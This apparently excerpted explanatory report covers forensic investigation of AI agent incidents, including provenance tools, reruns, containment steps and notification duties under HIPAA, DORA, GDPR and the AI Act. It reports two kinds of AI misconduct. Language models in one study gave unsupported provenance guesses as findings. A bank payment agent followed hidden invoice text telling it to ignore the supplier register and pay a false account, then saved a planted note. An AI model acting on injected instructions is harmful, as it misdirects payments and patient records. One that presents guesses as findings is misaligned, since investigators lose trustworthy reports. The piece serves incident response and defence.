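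Origin analyses the source code before any incident. It follows data from each possible entry point through the program's variables, and sorts functions into groups such as receiving input, using memory and assembling prompts. Developers have to label some of the functions (2.4–8.9% in the tests), and Origin infers the labels for the rest.

After an incident, an analyst uses the log to decide which groups to examine. The analyst first runs a query to check, for example, whether data from memory can reach a prompt and then the user. From the result, the analyst picks the likely start and end points, then runs a second query to find the paths between them.

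In one test, an attacker sent a chat assistant called Quivr a message containing false information, which Quivr saved in its chat history and later repeated to another user. The first pair of queries showed that the false answer came from the chat history, and a second pair traced the message back to the function that receives users' messages.

Cai and colleagues found the correct entry point in all eight incidents they tested, across five applications. The first query reduced the variables to inspect to between 6% and 36% of the total. These results are promising, but the researchers chose the incidents themselves and knew the right answers. Their only test with outside participants involved four people and covered labelling functions, not investigating incidents.

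Origin's main limitation is that it handles only programs whose code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model chooses each next step, so Origin would suit the bank only if its payment agent follows a fixed workflow. They also don't mention log tampering in their threat model. Tampering wouldn't affect the code analysis, but a false log could lead the analyst to examine the wrong part of the program.

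### Finding other affected runs

Once the investigators have found the hidden text, they can search for other tasks it affected:

- tasks that read the same invoice, or other documents containing similar text
- tasks that read anything else from the same sender
- payments to the account ending 4471
- tasks that read the note the agent saved

Suppose the last search finds that the agent used the note that afternoon to prepare a €2,300 payment to the company for window cleaning. The payment is due to go out on 3 July. The agent never opened the June invoice during that task, so a search for the invoice alone would have missed the payment.

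AgentTracer could in principle follow such a chain by looking for the earlier call that created the note. In a trial of 45 attacks that spanned separate sessions, it found the right log line more than 85% of the time. Yao and colleagues left the trial out of their main results because the sample was too small.

### Mistake, fraud or compromise?

An agent that pays a false account number on an invoice may have been hijacked, or it may have fallen for ordinary invoice fraud that could also have fooled a clerk. Investigators can tell which happened from the wording of the invoice.

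| Finding | Genuine change | Agent's mistake | Ordinary invoice fraud | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company confirms the new account | Yes | No | No | No |
| The invoice contains the new number | Usually | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice tells the agent to act against the bank's rules | No | No | No | Yes |

The invoice in this case contained hidden text instructing the agent to ignore the register and save the new number, which points to a compromise. To test whether the text caused the payment, the bank can rerun the task on a copy of the agent connected to a fake payment service. Suppose the agent pays the false account in 12 of 20 runs with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it. If the text made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur in about one in 44,000 such tests.

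Reruns don't always give such a clear answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, reran the task from one simulated banking incident twice unchanged and twice without the suspected source. The harmful action did not recur in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the source had contributed to it.

### Correct answers that the records do not support

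Yun and colleagues mainly study a different risk, that an investigator guesses correctly and reports the guess as a finding. In 64 cases from a simulated bank, they asked two language models to reconstruct where a value, such as an account number, had come from.

In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account in it. The agent's note cited "in-3" as the basis for the payment, and a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. Without the table, an investigator can see that the bill contains the account number, but not that the agent cited the bill.

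Suppose *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* the table that matches labels to records. The records that contain the value and that the agent cited are

$$J = H \cap \{m(b) : b \in B\}.$$

Without *m*, the records still settled the question in 36 of the 64 cases, for example because the agent had cited nothing. In the other 28, the answer depended on the table, so the only justified response without it was to leave the question open:

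| In the 28 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: unsupported answer | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported answers that happened to be right | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

Consulting a second model would not always have helped, because in 11 cases both models made the same unsupported guess and it was right. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer every time. The models made mistakes even with the full table, so investigators should use ordinary software for such checks where they can.

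The study covers only 13 kinds of task in one simulated bank, assumes that nobody altered the logs, and doesn't test human investigators. It can't show how often real incident reports contain guesses. A citation also doesn't prove that the cited record influenced the agent.

### What a regulator or court can rely on

A regulator usually can't compare a report with the full truth. It can only check whether the records it received support each finding. The bank should therefore list the records behind each claim and say which questions remain open:

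| Claim | What the bank can say |
|---|---|
| The agent paid the account ending 4471 | Supported by the trace and the payment service's record |
| That number was in the invoice before the payment | Supported by the stored copy of the invoice |
| The agent cited the invoice as the source | Supported only if the bank kept the table of labels |
| The hidden text caused the payment | Likely, given the reruns |
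| The company's own staff wrote the text | Unresolved |

Investigators should state in their report which version of the records they used. If a missing table turns up a month later, a claim can go from a guess to a supported finding without any change in its wording. A court may see little difference at first, but the other side's lawyer can ask which record proves the claim.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly suggest grading each claim by the evidence available to the party making it. They note that forensics for AI systems still has no agreed standards of evidence or common way to express uncertainty.

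### Containment in order

The bank shouldn't wait for a final report before limiting the damage. Goli recommends a tested procedure to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel queued actions. A full sequence has five steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** The bank pauses new tasks and tool calls but keeps the agent's current state for the investigators.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** This blocks any copy of the agent that is still running, and anyone who has stolen the token. If other agents share the token, they stop too.
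3. **Cancel queued actions.** Revoking the token may not affect the €2,300 payment, because the payment service has already accepted it. Staff have to cancel it there.
4. **Remove planted memories.** The bank copies the false note, checks for others from the same source, and deletes them or marks them as unusable. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the diversion as soon as it restarts.
5. **Reverse what can be reversed.** The bank follows up its request to freeze the €18,400, corrects any records the agent changed and notifies anyone who may have acted on them.

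The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators keep a known good version of the agent to restore and have a person approve any request to delete logs. Before the bank returns the agent to normal work, it should send the same invoice through a test copy. The bank could then limit the agent at first to small payments to accounts already in the register.

### A payment and a medical record

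The bank knows how much money went missing and which account received it. If the recipient has already moved the money, the bank may not get it back but can still pay the cleaning company, so the loss is financial.

Suppose hidden text in a referral letter makes a hospital's agent delete the penicillin allergy from a patient's record at 9:00, and staff notice at 15:00. They can restore the entry in a minute, but a doctor may have prescribed penicillin in the meantime, and a pharmacy or another hospital may have copied the incorrect record. The hospital has to find everyone who opened or received the record during those six hours, starting with whoever is treating the patient now.

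The hospital should also keep the false version in the record's history, along with the times it was entered and corrected. Clinicians may need this to understand why a colleague made a decision that afternoon.

Some actions can't easily be undone. The gym-booking agent that ASD described in August could not reverse its removal of another customer from a waiting list. In a hospital, restoring a patient's place on a waiting list doesn't bring back an appointment that has already passed.

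### The cost of stopping an agent by mistake

Halting an agent is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the interruption. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, the condition is

$$pL > C.$$

Suppose stopping the payment agent for an hour costs €500 in staff time. If only one alarm in 810 is real, as in the earlier example of the two-stage auditor, *L* would have to exceed €405,000 for stopping to be worthwhile. Once the cleaning company has confirmed that its account has not changed, *p* might be 50%, and stopping would be worthwhile if *L* exceeded €1,000. A bank therefore shouldn't stop its agent at every alarm, but it should stop it quickly once someone has confirmed that a payment went to the wrong account.

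The bank can also hold the suspicious payment, block payments to new accounts or give the agent read-only access, without stopping it completely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and designs that keep some functions working when others fail. These measures disrupt less than a complete stop, so the bank can use them on weaker evidence.

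For a hospital, *C* can include harm to patients. If an agent prepares medication lists and staff no longer have time to do it by hand, a sudden stop could cause missed doses. The hospital should keep and practise a manual procedure. An attacker who knows that every alarm stops the agent could also set off alarms to disrupt the hospital's work.

### When the duty to notify begins

Several laws require operators to report incidents, but their clocks start at different moments.

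| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, for US health care | When the hospital knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Patients: without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days |
| DORA, for EU financial firms | When the firm classifies the incident as major, with an outer limit based on when it became aware | First notice: within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness |
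| GDPR, for personal data in the EU | When the organisation becomes aware of the breach | Data protection authority: 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| US federal rule for banks | When the bank determines that a serious disruption has occurred | Main federal regulator: 36 hours |

Under HIPAA, reasonable diligence means the care expected of someone trying to comply with the law in similar circumstances. The law also treats the hospital as knowing what any of its staff know, except the person responsible for the breach. The 60 days may therefore start when a nurse notices a misdirected file, even if no manager has heard of it. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the US health department within the same 60 days.

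DORA requires a second report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the second. If a firm does not recognise an incident as major until after the first day, it then has four hours to send the first notice.

The diverted €18,400 would probably not count as a major incident by itself. One of DORA's tests is a loss above €100,000, and another is malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. It's unclear whether the second covers an agent that followed an outsider's instructions while using its own valid login. Smaller incidents with the same apparent cause can count together if they recur within six months. Six payments of this size would pass the loss threshold, so whether the bank has to report can depend on how many other affected runs investigators find.

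The EU's AI Act adds duties for serious incidents once its rules on high-risk systems apply. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that an organisation using such a system must inform the provider and the authorities, and must take over the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider. The Act also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

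### Does poor logging delay or weaken these duties?

Under DORA and the GDPR, poor logging can delay notification, because the deadlines depend on what the organisation knows. A bank that never compares payments with its supplier register may not become aware of the diversion until the cleaning company complains. Both laws separately require organisations to protect their systems, so a regulator could still penalise the bank for inadequate monitoring.

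HIPAA's 60-day limit for notifying patients of a breach starts when the hospital would have found the breach with reasonable diligence, even if the discovery came later. Suppose an agent emails 40 patients' records to a stranger on 1 March, and the hospital learns of it on 1 September. If a reasonable weekly review would have found the email by 8 March, the deadline was 7 May. The hospital might argue that its logs lacked the detail needed to find the leak, and a regulator could answer that a diligent hospital would have kept better logs. The rule doesn't settle this, but the hospital's argument will weaken as detailed agent logs become more common.

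Poor logs can also force the hospital to notify many more patients. HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If the log shows only that the agent read the medication table and sent out a file, the hospital may be unable to rule out any of the 12,000 patients in that table. It might then have to notify all of them, even though a fuller log would have narrowed the list to 40.

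That presumption helps patients only once someone discovers the disclosure. If the logs are poor and nobody outside the hospital complains, the 40 patients may never hear about it, even though the legal deadline has passed.
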